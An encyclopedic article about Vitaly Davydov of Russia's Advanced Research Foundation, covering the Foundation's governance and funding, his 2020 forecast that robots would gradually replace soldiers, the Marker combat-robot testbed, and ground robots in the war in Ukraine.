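# Vitaly Davydov of Russia's Advanced Research Foundation: career, post and public statements

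## What the Advanced Research Foundation is and how it works

Vitaly Davydov is a Russian defence-research official. He has been a deputy director general of the Advanced Research Foundation, the state body that funds high-risk military research in Russia, and has headed its Scientific and Technical Council. Readers outside Russia know him mainly for telling a Russian news agency in April 2020 that robots would gradually replace soldiers in combat. How much weight to give that remark depends largely on what the Foundation does, which its nickname, "the Russian DARPA", only partly conveys. The Foundation orders research and pays for demonstrators, working models that prove a technology feasible, but others decide whether the army gets weapons from them.

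The foundation's Russian name is Фонд перспективных исследований, shortened to ФПИ, or FPI in Latin letters. English-language writers have also called it the ARF, the Future Research Fund and the Foundation for Advanced Research.

### Why Russia set it up

The United States created DARPA, its Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency, in 1958 in response to the Soviet Sputnik satellite. In 2010 Dmitry Medvedev, then Russia's president, said his country had no effective counterpart, according to a legal summary by JD Supra (2013). Dmitry Rogozin, the deputy prime minister in charge of the defence industry, lobbied for one. The lower house of parliament passed the bill to create the Foundation on 28 September 2012 and the upper house passed it on 10 October, according to RIA Novosti's *Putin Signs 'DARPA' Future Research Fund Bill* (2012). President Vladimir Putin signed it on 16 October as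 Federal Law 174-FZ, and the Foundation became a legal entity on 21 December.

*Принят закон о Фонде перспективных исследований* (2012), a notice from Siberian Federal University, summarises the law on the Foundation. The Foundation is meant to support high-risk research for defence and state security that could produce something qualitatively new. The law requires it to work out which threats matter, choose lines of research, find and commission ideas, and develop them until theory or experiment shows that practical use is possible and worthwhile, which is well short of a finished product.

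Klabukov, Kramnik and Lebedev (2013), in *Фонд перспективных исследований в системе оборонных инноваций*, a report for the public council of the government's Military-Industrial Commission, argued that lack of money was no longer Russia's main problem. In their view, no state body could set a technical task, form an idea of how to solve it and then see the work through to a result. Inventions tended to fail between the one-off laboratory device and a technology that a factory could use, a stage they called the "valley of death", and they wanted the Foundation to work there. Some officials had the larger hope that a revived defence industry would pull the rest of the economy along. Tsymbal (2013), in *What Russia's Economy Should Expect from the Adoption of the Federal Law*, noted that sceptics thought such hopes groundless.

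### Who governs it

A 15-seat board of trustees heads the foundation. Seven members represent the president, seven represent the government, and the director general holds the last seat, according to JD Supra's summary. Putin appointed the other 14 trustees in January 2013, with Rogozin as chairman, TASS reported. The trustees choose the managing directors and propose a candidate for director general, whom the president appoints.

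The first director general was Andrei Grigoriev, a retired lieutenant general and a member of the Military-Industrial Commission. In *Military Research Agency Chief Appointed*, Medetsky quoted Rogozin as saying the job called for a "fireball" with a sense for the newest things. Alexander Golts, a well-known defence journalist, had heard nothing noteworthy about Grigoriev.

Maxim Vakshtein succeeded Grigoriev, but the date of the change is uncertain. Vakshtein was in the post by early 2025, when he gave a long interview to the Russian electronics journal Электроника, *Планирование развития отрасли и выстраивание эффективных кооперационных цепочек* (2025). That interview is the latest firm evidence of who leads the Foundation. It is reasonable to assume that he still leads it in late 2026, but this is unconfirmed.

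### From an idea to a demonstrator

Vakshtein says every project starts from a threat that the Foundation wants to counter, which can be as broad as falling behind other countries technologically. One task under discussion in 2025 was to build Russian lithography machines, which print circuits onto chips. He thought this task comparable in scale to an atomic or space programme.

The Foundation next needs a partner that wants the result, whom Vakshtein called the "functional customer". In defence work this is usually one of the armed or security services, or an arms company working for them. The Foundation and the customer write the technical requirements together. The Foundation then looks for people who can meet those requirements, usually in several organisations at once, and as a rule puts the organisation that will assemble the final device in charge. In some cases the search for a capable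 team took years.

Any outside developer can also propose an idea, though Vakshtein admitted that an unsolicited proposal is unlikely to match the Foundation's current tasks. Staff will help an applicant rework the idea or keep the applicant in mind for later. The Foundation often keeps defence projects out of public view, but it can hold an open competition when a technology also has civilian uses. Competitors solve a test problem from the same field, and the best solution wins regardless of price.

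Applicants have to defend their proposals before one of three bodies, depending on the kind of support. The Foundation explains this in *О Фонде перспективных исследований*, an undated set of slides with figures up to 2023.

| Most the Foundation will pay | Duration | Who hears the defence |
|---|---|---|
| 3 million roubles | up to 1 year | Management board |
| 15 million roubles | up to 1 year | Scientific and Technical Council |
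| 30 million roubles a year | up to 3 years | Board of trustees |
| 2 billion roubles | 2–3 years | Scientific and Technical Council |

The last row is the full-scale project. The smaller sums go to preliminary studies, exploratory laboratories and help putting results into use. A contract follows two to six months after the application. The arrangement is slightly odd, because the trustees consider a laboratory at 30 million roubles a year while projects worth many times more go to the council that Davydov headed.

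The Foundation usually takes a full project from level 3 to level 6 on the technology readiness scale, which engineers use to measure how mature a technology is. Level 1 means that someone has observed a basic principle, and level 9 means that a system has been proven in use. At level 3 a team is still defining the concept and checking whether it is feasible, and by level 6 it has a prototype to demonstrate.

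The Foundation assigns each project a curator, an expert in the field who meets the developers almost every week. The state covers the whole cost and pays market wages, but the contractor makes no profit. The state also owns the resulting intellectual property, and the developer automatically receives a licence to use it.

The larger difference from ordinary state contracts is how the Foundation treats failure. Under a standard Russian development contract, such as one a ministry signs for new equipment, the contractor must meet every requirement fixed at the start. Vakshtein said such a contractor has no right to make a mistake and no room to try several approaches. A team working with the Foundation may change its approach partway through. If it still fails and expert reviewers agree that the reasons were objective, the Foundation accepts the cost of the work done, and the team doesn't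 have to return the money it has spent.

Outright failures seem to be rare. Vakshtein recalled only a handful of cases in which physics turned out to be "against" the idea. More often, he told Электроника, the Foundation settles for more modest performance that still has some practical use. A body with a mandate for high-risk research ought to fail fairly often. Adjusting targets along the way is sensible management, but it makes it hard to judge from a low failure count how ambitious the projects were or how well they went.

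The results of the Foundation's projects vary a lot. *Artificial Intelligence in Russia* (2020), from CNA, an American research organisation that follows the Russian military, named the Foundation as a key developer of Vityaz, an unmanned submersible that reached the bottom of the Mariana Trench in May 2020 and navigated there on its own. The same survey covered Marker, a ground robot on which the Foundation tested military AI. Vakshtein gave the example of a project on infrared sensors. Since nobody needs a bare sensor, the team built a complete instrument for trials in real conditions. He expected it to fall short of some of the user's operating requirements, but its purpose was to show what the technology could do.

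### Handing the result over

The Foundation then hands its results to the Ministry of Defence, the Ministry of Industry and Trade, a state corporation or another customer, which may order a normal development contract and, after that, serial production. Vakshtein said explicitly that the Foundation's work reaches neither stage. Its job is to remove the technical risk so that a customer can place the order with confidence.

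In 2013, Klabukov and his co-authors proposed a larger role for the Foundation. It would pay for development up to a finished prototype, then remain the project's guardian through state trials until the armed forces adopted the product. They warned that without this support, gaps elsewhere in the Russian system would make even the Foundation's most successful work "strategically fruitless". Having a functional customer partly addresses this concern because a future user is involved from the start, though that customer doesn't have to buy the product after helping to write its requirements.

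The Foundation's slides give a total of 878 pieces of intellectual property for 2013–2023. Ministries, other federal bodies and state corporations received 253 of them, or 29 per cent. Another 514 were licensed to organisations, 81 were in use in the Foundation's own unfinished projects, and 30 were being transferred to users.

Those numbers account for every item, but the Foundation counts a result as put to use even if it has only been transferred, licensed, or used in a planning document or another Foundation project. Since every developer gets a licence automatically, a good part of the 514 may be teams holding licences to their own work. None of the figures measures how many results ended up in equipment that soldiers use.

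### Money, staff and the DARPA comparison

The early budget figures contradict one another. In early 2013 Medetsky reported a budget of 150 million roubles for that year, while the Foundation looked for an office and staff, and said Rogozin hoped for at least 3 billion annually in future years. A year later Panin (2014), in *Weapons Research Agency Strives To Rival U.S. Counterpart*, reported a rise from 2.3 billion in 2013 to 3.3 billion in 2014. *Military Research Foundation to Receive $100M in 2014* (2014), published by The Moscow Times on the same day, also gave 3.3 billion for 2014, but cited the Foundation's spokesman as saying this was a cut of 12.5 per cent, which would put the 2013 figure near 3.8 billion. At least one of these two accounts of 2013 must be wrong. The 2014 figure is more reliable because both articles give it.

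In TASS's *No reduction in Advanced Research Foundation effectiveness expected despite funding cuts*, Davydov said that an expected ten-per-cent budget cut would delay some projects without doing much harm. A project funded at the current 2-billion ceiling over three years would have taken about a fifth of the Foundation's 2014 budget each year. Either very few projects come near the ceiling, or the Foundation now has much more money than it did in 2014.

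In January 2014 the 3.3 billion roubles was worth about $100 million, while DARPA had roughly $2.8 billion. The Foundation then employed 30 people, though it had planned for about 100, and was running 12 main projects chosen from 1,000 proposals. RIA Novosti had written of about 150 projects when Putin signed the law. DARPA has since grown to about 1,100 employees and a budget of $4.3 billion in fiscal 2026.

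CNA called the Foundation and DARPA "roughly analogous", which is fair in terms of purpose, since both pay outsiders to attempt things that may not work. Differences in expertise and planning probably matter more than the gap in money. Igor Korotchenko, editor of the Russian magazine *National Defense*, told Panin that Russia lacked the specialists to spot promising fields, and that the proposals reaching the Foundation drew mostly on old research. He also thought that Russian planners looked three to five years ahead where DARPA looked ten to twenty. Golts made a similar complaint about expertise and added that secrecy would keep new technology from reaching civilian industry. Both men were speaking in the Foundation's first year or so, and Korotchenko said it was too early to judge. Their remarks are evidence about the conditions it started in, some of which it may have outgrown.

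Unlike DARPA, which is part of the US Department of Defense, the Foundation answers to the Russian government as a whole. TASS reported that this was because Rogozin wanted it to serve the Interior Ministry and the Federal Security Service (FSB) as well as the armed forces. A deputy director such as Davydov can therefore speak with some authority about what Russian engineers are trying to build, but has no say over what the Ministry of Defence will buy or how commanders will use it.

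## Davydov's career and his duties at the Foundation

Very little of Davydov's career is on the public record. Only two dates from his time at the Foundation are well attested. On 23 March, almost certainly in 2015, TASS quoted him as a deputy director general and the head of the Scientific and Technical Council. On 21 April 2020, RIA Novosti published the interview about robots that made him known abroad. Thomas (2021) used that interview as a source on the Marker robot in *Russian Robotics*, a study that the American research organisation MITRE produced for the US Army. Press coverage and the Foundation's published slides do not make clear where Davydov trained, what he did before joining the Foundation, or when he arrived.

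The TASS report gives a day and a month but no year, though it is probably from 2015. It puts the Foundation's planned allocation for the year at 4.5 billion roubles, one billion more than the year before. The implied figure of 3.5 billion for the earlier year is close to the Foundation's 2014 budget of 3.3 billion.

In July 2011, shortly before the Foundation was created, the German broadcaster DW quoted a Vitaly Davydov, deputy chief of the Russian space agency Roscosmos, on plans to sink the International Space Station in the Pacific at the end of its life. The timing would allow for a move from Roscosmos to the Foundation, but there is no confirmation that this was the same person.

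Whether and when Davydov left is also uncertain. Andrei Grigoriev, the first director general, was still in charge on 30 July 2020, three months after the robot interview. TASS's *Hi-tech firm to create new system of psycho-physical selection for Russian Army* reports his description that day of a project on the psychological and physical testing of recruits. Maxim Vakshtein took over between August 2020 and early 2025. OpenSanctions, a database that combines sanctions lists with company registers, lists Vakshtein as director general and doesn't mention Davydov in its entry on the Foundation. This is weak evidence that Davydov has left, because company registers normally name an organisation's head but not the deputies. His time in office began in 2015 or earlier and lasted until at least April 2020.

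### The Scientific and Technical Council

The council hears the full-scale projects and some smaller requests, so its chairman would have seen proposals from every field the Foundation covers when they came up for a funding decision. The Russian word for such a hearing, защита, is also used for the defence of a dissertation.

It is harder to judge how much personal power this gave Davydov, because the Foundation's slides don't cover who sits on the council, how it votes, or whether the director general can overrule it. The slides also describe recent practice, and the sums may have been different when Davydov chaired the council.

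Sputnik's *Russian programmers busy creating tech to protect against information warfare*, which appears to date from 2017, reported that the Foundation had more than fifty projects in progress in over forty laboratories. If all of these were full projects lasting two to three years, then to keep the number steady the council would have had to approve between 17 and 25 a year, or about two a month at most. It would also have heard proposals that it turned down. That workload is manageable for a serious review, but it's a lot of unrelated technology for one chairman to follow. The curators of individual projects would have known much more about the state of any particular machine.

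### How the deputies divided the work

Sputnik listed three areas of research at the Foundation: chemistry, biology and medicine; physics and technology; and information. Two of Davydov's fellow deputies had titles that matched areas on this list.

Igor Denisov was deputy director general for physicotechnical research. Before the submersible Vityaz made its dive in 2020, he told TASS about the Foundation's plan for a deep-sea vehicle. He said no device could then operate autonomously in the deepest parts of the ocean. He expected such a vehicle to be useful for mapping the seabed, examining sunken objects and prospecting for minerals.

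Sergei Garbuk was deputy director general for information research. In June 2018, TASS reported, he told a conference in Tatarstan about a joint project with Roscosmos to test quantum key distribution from the International Space Station. Quantum key distribution sends encryption keys as quantum states of light, so anyone who intercepts a key disturbs it and can be detected. Garbuk expected a demonstration prototype in about three years, which would show the method's speed and level of distortion.

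His duties also extended to politics. In the Sputnik article, he described research on countering what he called destructive informational attacks, which he said included foreign propaganda and online material that encourages teenagers to kill themselves. He added that the Foundation needed to learn to distinguish dangerous influence from influence that posed no significant threat.

The title TASS gave for Davydov in 2015 did not mention a research area, most likely because he ran the review of projects across all the areas, while Denisov and Garbuk each oversaw one. He could also have been responsible for chemistry, biology and medicine, where the deputy's name is unknown, but none of his known statements suggest this.

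The Foundation had its own specialists for robotics, and in late 2015 it set up a national centre for robotics technology, which Oleg Martyanov came to head. In June 2020, about ten weeks after Davydov's interview, Martyanov told TASS about a drone designed to take off vertically from a ship and land on it again. He said landing was difficult because the deck would be moving forward and rolling on the waves while the wind blew from the side. He also said the Foundation was building the drone with Novik, a company from a town near Moscow.

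Denisov also spoke about robots, including in at least two joint interviews with Martyanov, in October 2015 and May 2019. In the first, with the radio station Ekho Moskvy, Denisov counted three kinds of machine as robots: remotely steered platforms, systems that make decisions automatically, and systems that make decisions without full knowledge of their surroundings. According to Thomas, the interview also covered the ideal of a fully autonomous robot that thinks and solves problems like a person. Military systems of the day were hard to describe in those terms, since all of them worked under some form of human control.

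When Davydov talked to RIA Novosti about robots in combat, he was probably speaking from his general view of the Foundation's work. At least two other officials there were closer to the engineering. As head of the council, Davydov would have known what the Foundation was funding and what it hoped to get, so he is still a reasonable source. But Martyanov's statements should count for more on how well a given robot worked.

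### His statement on the budget

The 2015 report is the only readily available example of Davydov speaking publicly about something other than robots. The government was considering cuts, and he told TASS that the Foundation, like other publicly funded bodies, would face the expected ten per cent reduction. He said current projects would take longer and new ones would start later, but he did not expect a "substantial reduction" in the Foundation's efficiency or the effectiveness of its research.

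TASS's figures make this more believable. A 10 per cent cut to the planned 4.5 billion roubles would have left the Foundation with 4.05 billion, still about 16 per cent more than the 3.5 billion implied for the previous year, before inflation. The cut would have meant a smaller increase than planned, so Davydov's calm about it is not surprising.

Davydov expected the cut to delay both projects already under way and those not yet started. The Foundation's later slides say that it reserves state funds for commitments on projects under way. If it did the same in 2015, the projects not yet started would have absorbed most of the cut. Since Davydov expected delays to both, either the reserve didn't cover every commitment or the Foundation preferred to spread the cut across all projects.

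His distinction between delay and effectiveness is more doubtful. The Foundation exists largely because Russian officials feared falling behind other countries, so its results are worth less if they come late. Davydov gave no measure of effectiveness, so nobody could check his forecast afterwards. He also had an interest in reassuring people, because he was a senior manager at the Foundation and its funding was under discussion.

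The Foundation's later project numbers are at least consistent with what he said. It had 12 main projects in January 2014 and more than 50 projects by about 2017. The two counts may not cover the same kinds of work, and neither measures quality, but a seriously damaging cut would probably have left the Foundation with fewer projects.

The statement is also evidence of what Davydov's job involved. Denisov, Garbuk and Martyanov mostly talked to reporters about particular technologies, while Davydov answered for the schedule and finances of the whole programme. This fits his position as head of the council. If money ran short, someone had to decide which projects could wait, and the council already heard the largest ones.

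## What Davydov told the press about combat robots, and what followed

Davydov made his best-known remark on 21 April 2020, when he told RIA Novosti, the Russian state news agency, that living fighters would gradually begin to give way to "robotic 'brothers' who can act faster, more accurately and more selectively than people". *Robots Will Replace Soldiers In Combat, Says Russia* (Atherton, 2020) quoted it in Forbes nine days later, and the English-language outlets that picked it up from Forbes used the same translation.

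The sentence in Forbes combines a forecast, that machines will replace soldiers, with a technical claim, that they fight better. Such statements usually come with a moral argument, that robots should do the fighting so that people don't have to die, but the sentence doesn't include it. Samuel Bendett, an analyst of Russian military robotics at CNA, attributed that argument to the Ministry of Defence, in comments to Forbes that Spry repeated in *Will Russia deploy squads of robotic soldiers on the battlefield by 2025?* The forecast, the technical claim and the moral argument could each be true without the others. For example, an army might well replace soldiers with machines that shoot worse, simply because it can accept losing the machines.

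### The forecast

Davydov's prediction is hard to fault because he gave no date or proportion and didn't name the jobs that robots would take first. Using one remote-controlled cart to carry ammunition would arguably count as the beginning of a gradual replacement. Other Russians made bolder predictions. According to a 2017 article in the Russian army's own journal, which Thomas summarised, robots would make up 30 per cent of the army's weapons and equipment by 2025.

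The Foundation itself had already taken up the idea by 2013, when it agreed to finance a "soldier of the future" project at the Kurchatov Institute, a large state research centre in Moscow. Its representative said the aim was to move people as far as possible from the line of fire and give them control of machines that would fight for them, according to The Moscow Times' *Kurchatov Institute Developing Robot Soldiers* (2013).

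In July 2016 Andrei Grigoriev, then the director general, made a more sweeping prediction. The state broadcaster RT ran his views under the title *War machine* (2016), and the Lifeboat Foundation's *Era of conventional wars over* quotes him as saying that "future warfare will involve operators and machines, not soldiers shooting at each other". He was predicting the end of infantry combat altogether, while Davydov spoke only of a gradual start. But Grigoriev still expected operators to be involved. The robots in Davydov's sentence seem to act on their own, though he may simply have left the operator out.

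Nadibaidze (2022), in *Russian Perceptions of Military AI, Automation, and Autonomy*, found that many Russian military policymakers and analysts outside the Foundation also expected advances in AI to let weapons eventually replace people on the battlefield. Some of their reasons were practical, since Russia has a very long border, fewer people to guard it with, and a smaller defence budget than the United States or China. Another reason was prestige. Nadibaidze quotes Vadim Kozyulin of the PIR Center, a Russian think tank, who called combat robots a symbol of the armed forces' renaissance and a signal that Russia was ready to challenge American technological leadership. As a senior official at a state research fund, Davydov had good reason to send that signal, so his remark is weak evidence that he had special knowledge of when the change would come.

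Russia was also at an early stage with armed drones. The first Russian model entered service only in late 2020, months after the interview, according to Marcinek and Han (2023) in *Russia's Asymmetric Response to 21st Century Strategic Competition*, a study for the American research organisation RAND. In Syria, a shortage of long-range strike drones had forced the military to send pilots on attack missions instead, according to the London think tank Chatham House.

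### Faster, more accurate, more selective

Speed and accuracy are fairly easy to measure. Russian military authors whom Thomas cites judged a combat robot largely by how quickly it dealt with a target and how likely it was to hit. Some evidence on both appeared a few months after the interview, when Khatri (2020) reported in *Russia's Combat Robot Shoots Faster And More Accurately Than Professional Shooters* that Marker, the Foundation's experimental armed robot, had hit flying discs with a Kalashnikov machine gun and struck small drones. The result is respectable, but flying discs are an easy test for a machine-vision system because they don't hide and shooting the wrong one matters little.

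Davydov's claim that robots can act "more selectively" is doubtful. He presumably meant that they can choose the right targets and leave everyone else alone. Bendett pointed out that the ministry, in making its case for robots, assumed that a sophisticated machine would eventually be able to tell military targets from civilian ones. Davydov, at least in translation, used the present tense "can". Al Bawaba's *Will Russia Replace Human Soldiers With Robots?* (2020), a summary of the Forbes article, noted that some Russian robots had underperformed in earlier combat tests and repeated Forbes's judgement that the technology for letting a machine decide to kill was not yet ready.

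The Foundation hadn't finished its own tests when Davydov spoke, so he was describing what it hoped to show. In June 2020 Oleg Martyanov, the head of its robotics centre, told TASS that Marker's final trials would take place the following year. He said the team would then report on problems including target recognition and the speed and precision of aiming.

### Marker as Davydov described it

DFNC's *Combat Robot “Marker” to be Completed in 2021* gives the fullest English version of Davydov's account of the hardware, which is more useful than his forecast. He said the Foundation planned a demonstrator of five robotic platforms and should finish the project in 2021. The platforms would carry interchangeable modules with small arms, a machine gun, a grenade launcher, or launchers for drones and loitering munitions, which circle over an area and destroy themselves by striking a target. Sputnik's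 *Russian Military Robot to Be Armed With Kamikaze Drones* (2020), published on the day of the RIA Novosti interview, added that the drones would scout as well as attack. Davydov also thought the project could help the Emergencies Ministry and the FSB, but said the Foundation had no power to put Marker into service.

The number five may not have been arbitrary. In late 2019 an unnamed source in the Russian defence industry told RIA Novosti that the army planned squads of five robots, each with its own task, according to the Chinese newspaper Global Times. One operator would be enough for all five, whereas earlier Russian robots had each needed at least five people to look after them. Davydov's demonstrator looks a lot like one of these squads, but the connection is a guess.

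Marker was supposed to do much by itself, but mostly not to choose whom to shoot. Army Recognition, a defence news site, said it had cameras, a laser rangefinder and neural-network software that could detect, identify and track targets. In one demonstration, the robot's turret followed the aim of an infantryman's rifle, and the robot fired after the soldier had confirmed the target. Marker could also launch a group of small drones that could work separately or together.

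The team was testing easier ways to give the robot orders. According to The Jewish Press (2020), Martyanov said in June 2020 that operators had first used a tablet. The developers then moved on to spoken commands so that a commander could address soldiers and robots in the same way.

### Who decides to fire

In the Forbes, Sputnik and DFNC accounts, Davydov never says who should decide to fire. His "robotic brothers" could be robots that aim by themselves but wait for a person's approval to fire, which keeps a human in the loop, or autonomous weapons that pick their own targets and fire.

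Officials in those years mostly described combat robots as being under human control. The Moscow Times (2015) reported that Russia wanted automated tanks and armoured vehicles that could choose and attack targets, but with human operators giving the final permission to fire. Bendett (2018) noted in *What Moscow Thinks About When It Thinks About War Robots* that the defence minister, Sergei Shoigu, implied in March 2018 that the armed forces already had remotely operated combat robots. Russian military authors whom Thomas cites wrote in 2019 that the army trusted only a human, working by remote control, with the decision to open fire. They also wrote that the software of Unikum, a system for controlling ten robots at once, could assign roles and search for targets, but that an operator was responsible for the attack.

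These statements are better evidence of what Russian robots could do at the time than of a lasting commitment. By contrast, in The Moscow Times' *Russian Army to Introduce New 'Robot Warriors'* (2016), deputy defence minister Pavel Popov spoke of future combat robots able to act independently on the battlefield. Shoigu later said that robots "capable of fighting on their own" had gone into serial production, a claim that the technology site TweakTown reported with some scepticism. Army Recognition quoted the Foundation itself as expecting combat robots to develop through "a gradual reduction in the role of the operator".

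Allik, Fahey and colleagues (2021), in *The Rise of Russia's Military Robots*, found that Russian planners had never specified how much autonomy they wanted. They expected it to grow gradually, and at different rates for moving, observing and attacking. Marcinek and Han thought Russian leaders might endorse fully autonomous weapons if these became technically feasible. Russia most likely kept people in the loop because its machines needed them, and it left open whether it would do so in the longer term. Davydov's silence is consistent with that position, but he can't be cited as a supporter or an opponent of human control.

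### How the remark changed on its way abroad

Forbes quoted Davydov's sentence accurately and gave the speaker, the agency and the date. But its headline, "Robots Will Replace Soldiers In Combat, Says Russia", attributed one deputy director's forecast to Russia as a whole and left out the word "gradually".

Al Bawaba, a Middle Eastern news site, followed with an article on 3 May. It kept Forbes's doubts about the technology, but reported that Russia was aiming to replace its soldiers and that the Ministry of Defence had pinned its hopes on Marker. It said tests would start towards the end of the year, although the Foundation had been testing the robot since 2019. The article made a research project look like a procurement plan by leaving out Davydov's point that the Foundation couldn't put anything into service.

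By 14 May an anonymous blogger had claimed in *Russia Says It's on the Brink of Robot Warfare* (2020) that the Kremlin was close to having an army of "Terminator-like robot soldiers". Spry's article for the entertainment site Syfy Wire went furthest. Spry wrote that the robots were due by 2025, that they would be stronger and faster than people and "infinitely more accurate", and that they were part of a Russian effort to field "self-aware weapons". Spry also warned readers that the reality would probably be much milder than the Terminator film.

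Davydov's quoted remarks contain no such date. The blogger attributed it to an unnamed Russian official who had spoken to RIA Novosti in 2019. That official was almost certainly the defence-industry source in the Global Times report, who forecast combat-robot units by 2025. Spry conflated the two. Anyone who knows Davydov only from that version would conclude that he made a bold prediction that failed, but his prediction was vague and had no deadline.

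### What became of Marker

Davydov gave a date for Marker that was nearly right. According to TASS's *Russia’s top brass to hold firing tests of latest combat robot* (2020), Grigoriev announced running and firing tests with Defence Ministry units for August 2020. Shephard Media's *Russian UGVs make headway of sorts* cites the Foundation as saying that the robot drove 100 kilometres without human control in the summer of 2021. That October, the Foundation handed a wheeled version to Roscosmos for field tests at the Vostochny launch site.

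Early in 2022 Yevgeny Dudorov, the head of Android Technics, which built Marker with the Foundation, said the work was complete. He thought the most important result was a way for ground robots to operate autonomously as a group. Atherton reported this in Popular Science's *Russia’s Marker robot is a testbed for its next-gen military tech*, which was more sober than the Forbes headline of two years before. He wrote that Marker "was never designed for combat", but that machines based on its features would be.

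Marker was meant to be a testbed from the start. Rovery's *Russia's FPI unveils Marker armed UGV* described it as one when the first footage appeared in February 2019. In TASS's *Marker robotic platform to be updated*, Grigoriev said in February 2021 that the Foundation was using it to try out technologies for a second generation of combat robots, which then existed only as concepts. TASS had blurred this point in June 2020 by reporting that the robot would go to the Ministry of Defence after its tests, although the words it quoted from Martyanov were about handing over "the results of our work".

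Just before Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022, Atherton expected robots to play a modest role there and did not expect Russia to use Marker at all. Bendett thought the ground robots Russia was most likely to use were the Uran-6, which clears mines, and the small scouting robots Scarab and Sphera. Russian engineers had already tried all three in Syria. In early 2023 Dmitry Rogozin, the former chairman of the Foundation's trustees, announced that a few Markers had arrived in the Donbas in eastern Ukraine, where much of the fighting was taking place. Rogozin had promoted the Foundation from the beginning, so his announcement is weak evidence that the robots did any fighting. Sending a few Markers there would in any case be a field trial, well short of adoption by the army.

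### Replacing soldiers in Ukraine

Davydov's account of what Russia wanted was reliable. Marcinek and Han concluded that the Russian military wanted to replace soldiers with machines rather than just equip them better. They thought the poor performance and low morale of Russian troops in Ukraine could make this more attractive, because robots would reduce the army's dependence on manpower.

They were much less confident that Russia could do it. They judged the country to be behind the United States, Israel and China, among others. Sanctions and export controls would make components harder to get, and the government was already trying to stop skilled people from leaving. Russia's innovation networks were also weak.

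The clearest numbers for ground robots come from Ukraine. The Telegraph's *Ukraine calls in 25,000 robots to be front-line ‘cavalry’* (2026) gives the size of the country's programme in its headline. These robots are on the way to the army, and many fewer may be working at the front on any given day. The total is still far more than the five platforms of Davydov's demonstrator.

Comparable figures for Russian ground robots are lacking. CSR North-West (2026), a Russian think tank, lists lighter armour for ground robots and mass production of small attack drones among the technologies changing the battlefield. It also claims that networked, robotic forces have cut artillery's reaction time from several hours to seconds. Russia's aerial drones are easier to count. Russia launched 472 Shahed attack drones in the night before 1 June 2025, according to Frontliner's *AI soldier*. But a Shahed is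 used like a cruise missile, so that figure is little evidence that machines are replacing infantry.

Ukrainian ground robots mostly do support work. Serhii Volkov, who commands a company of them in Ukraine's 110th Mechanized Brigade, said in ArmyInform's *Robotic tanks may appear in the near future* (2025) that they evacuate the wounded, carry ammunition, water and food to forward positions, and do some reconnaissance. They have also begun to fight. In April 2026, RAND's *Robots Just Captured a Russian Position in Ukraine* (2026) described one such success, though its title also included advice not to worry about "real-life Terminators just yet".

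In CNN's *‘Robots don’t bleed’*, Robert Tollast, a land-warfare researcher at the Royal United Services Institute in London, explained that these machines are in demand because drones watch the front so closely that moving near it has become almost deadly, and a robot can go in a soldier's place. This supports the moral argument much better than the technical one, because a supply robot only has to be expendable. It doesn't have to be faster or more accurate than a person, let alone more selective.

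Decisions about strikes are changing more slowly. Frontliner reported that in Ukraine, technology now gathers, processes and analyses much of the information, but humans still make the final decision.

Ukrainian forecasts have become bolder than anything Davydov said. prm.ua's *War without people* (2025) predicted that robots would fight one another in 2026. In May 2026 Tollast told The Telegraph that "we're counting down" to such a fight, so it evidently hadn't happened yet. prm.ua's *Armed Forces of Ukraine Eye Robot Revolution* (2026) described plans to radically overhaul the infantry around robotic systems. In Komersant Ukrainian's *Half of the infantry could be replaced by robots*, the member of parliament Ruslan Gorbenko said ground robots could perform about 30 per cent of the infantry's tasks by the end of 2026 and 50 per cent by 2027.

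Gorbenko also spoke of replacing 30 per cent of the infantry as if this were the same thing, but a soldier who no longer has to carry water still has to hold the trench. Tollast doubted that ground robots could hold territory by themselves and compared them to tanks without infantry support. In Online.UA's *Robots won't replace people completely in Russia's war against Ukraine*, Oleksandr Yabchanka, a Ukrainian company commander with robots under his command, valued them for logistics and evacuating the wounded but thought the front would still need people.
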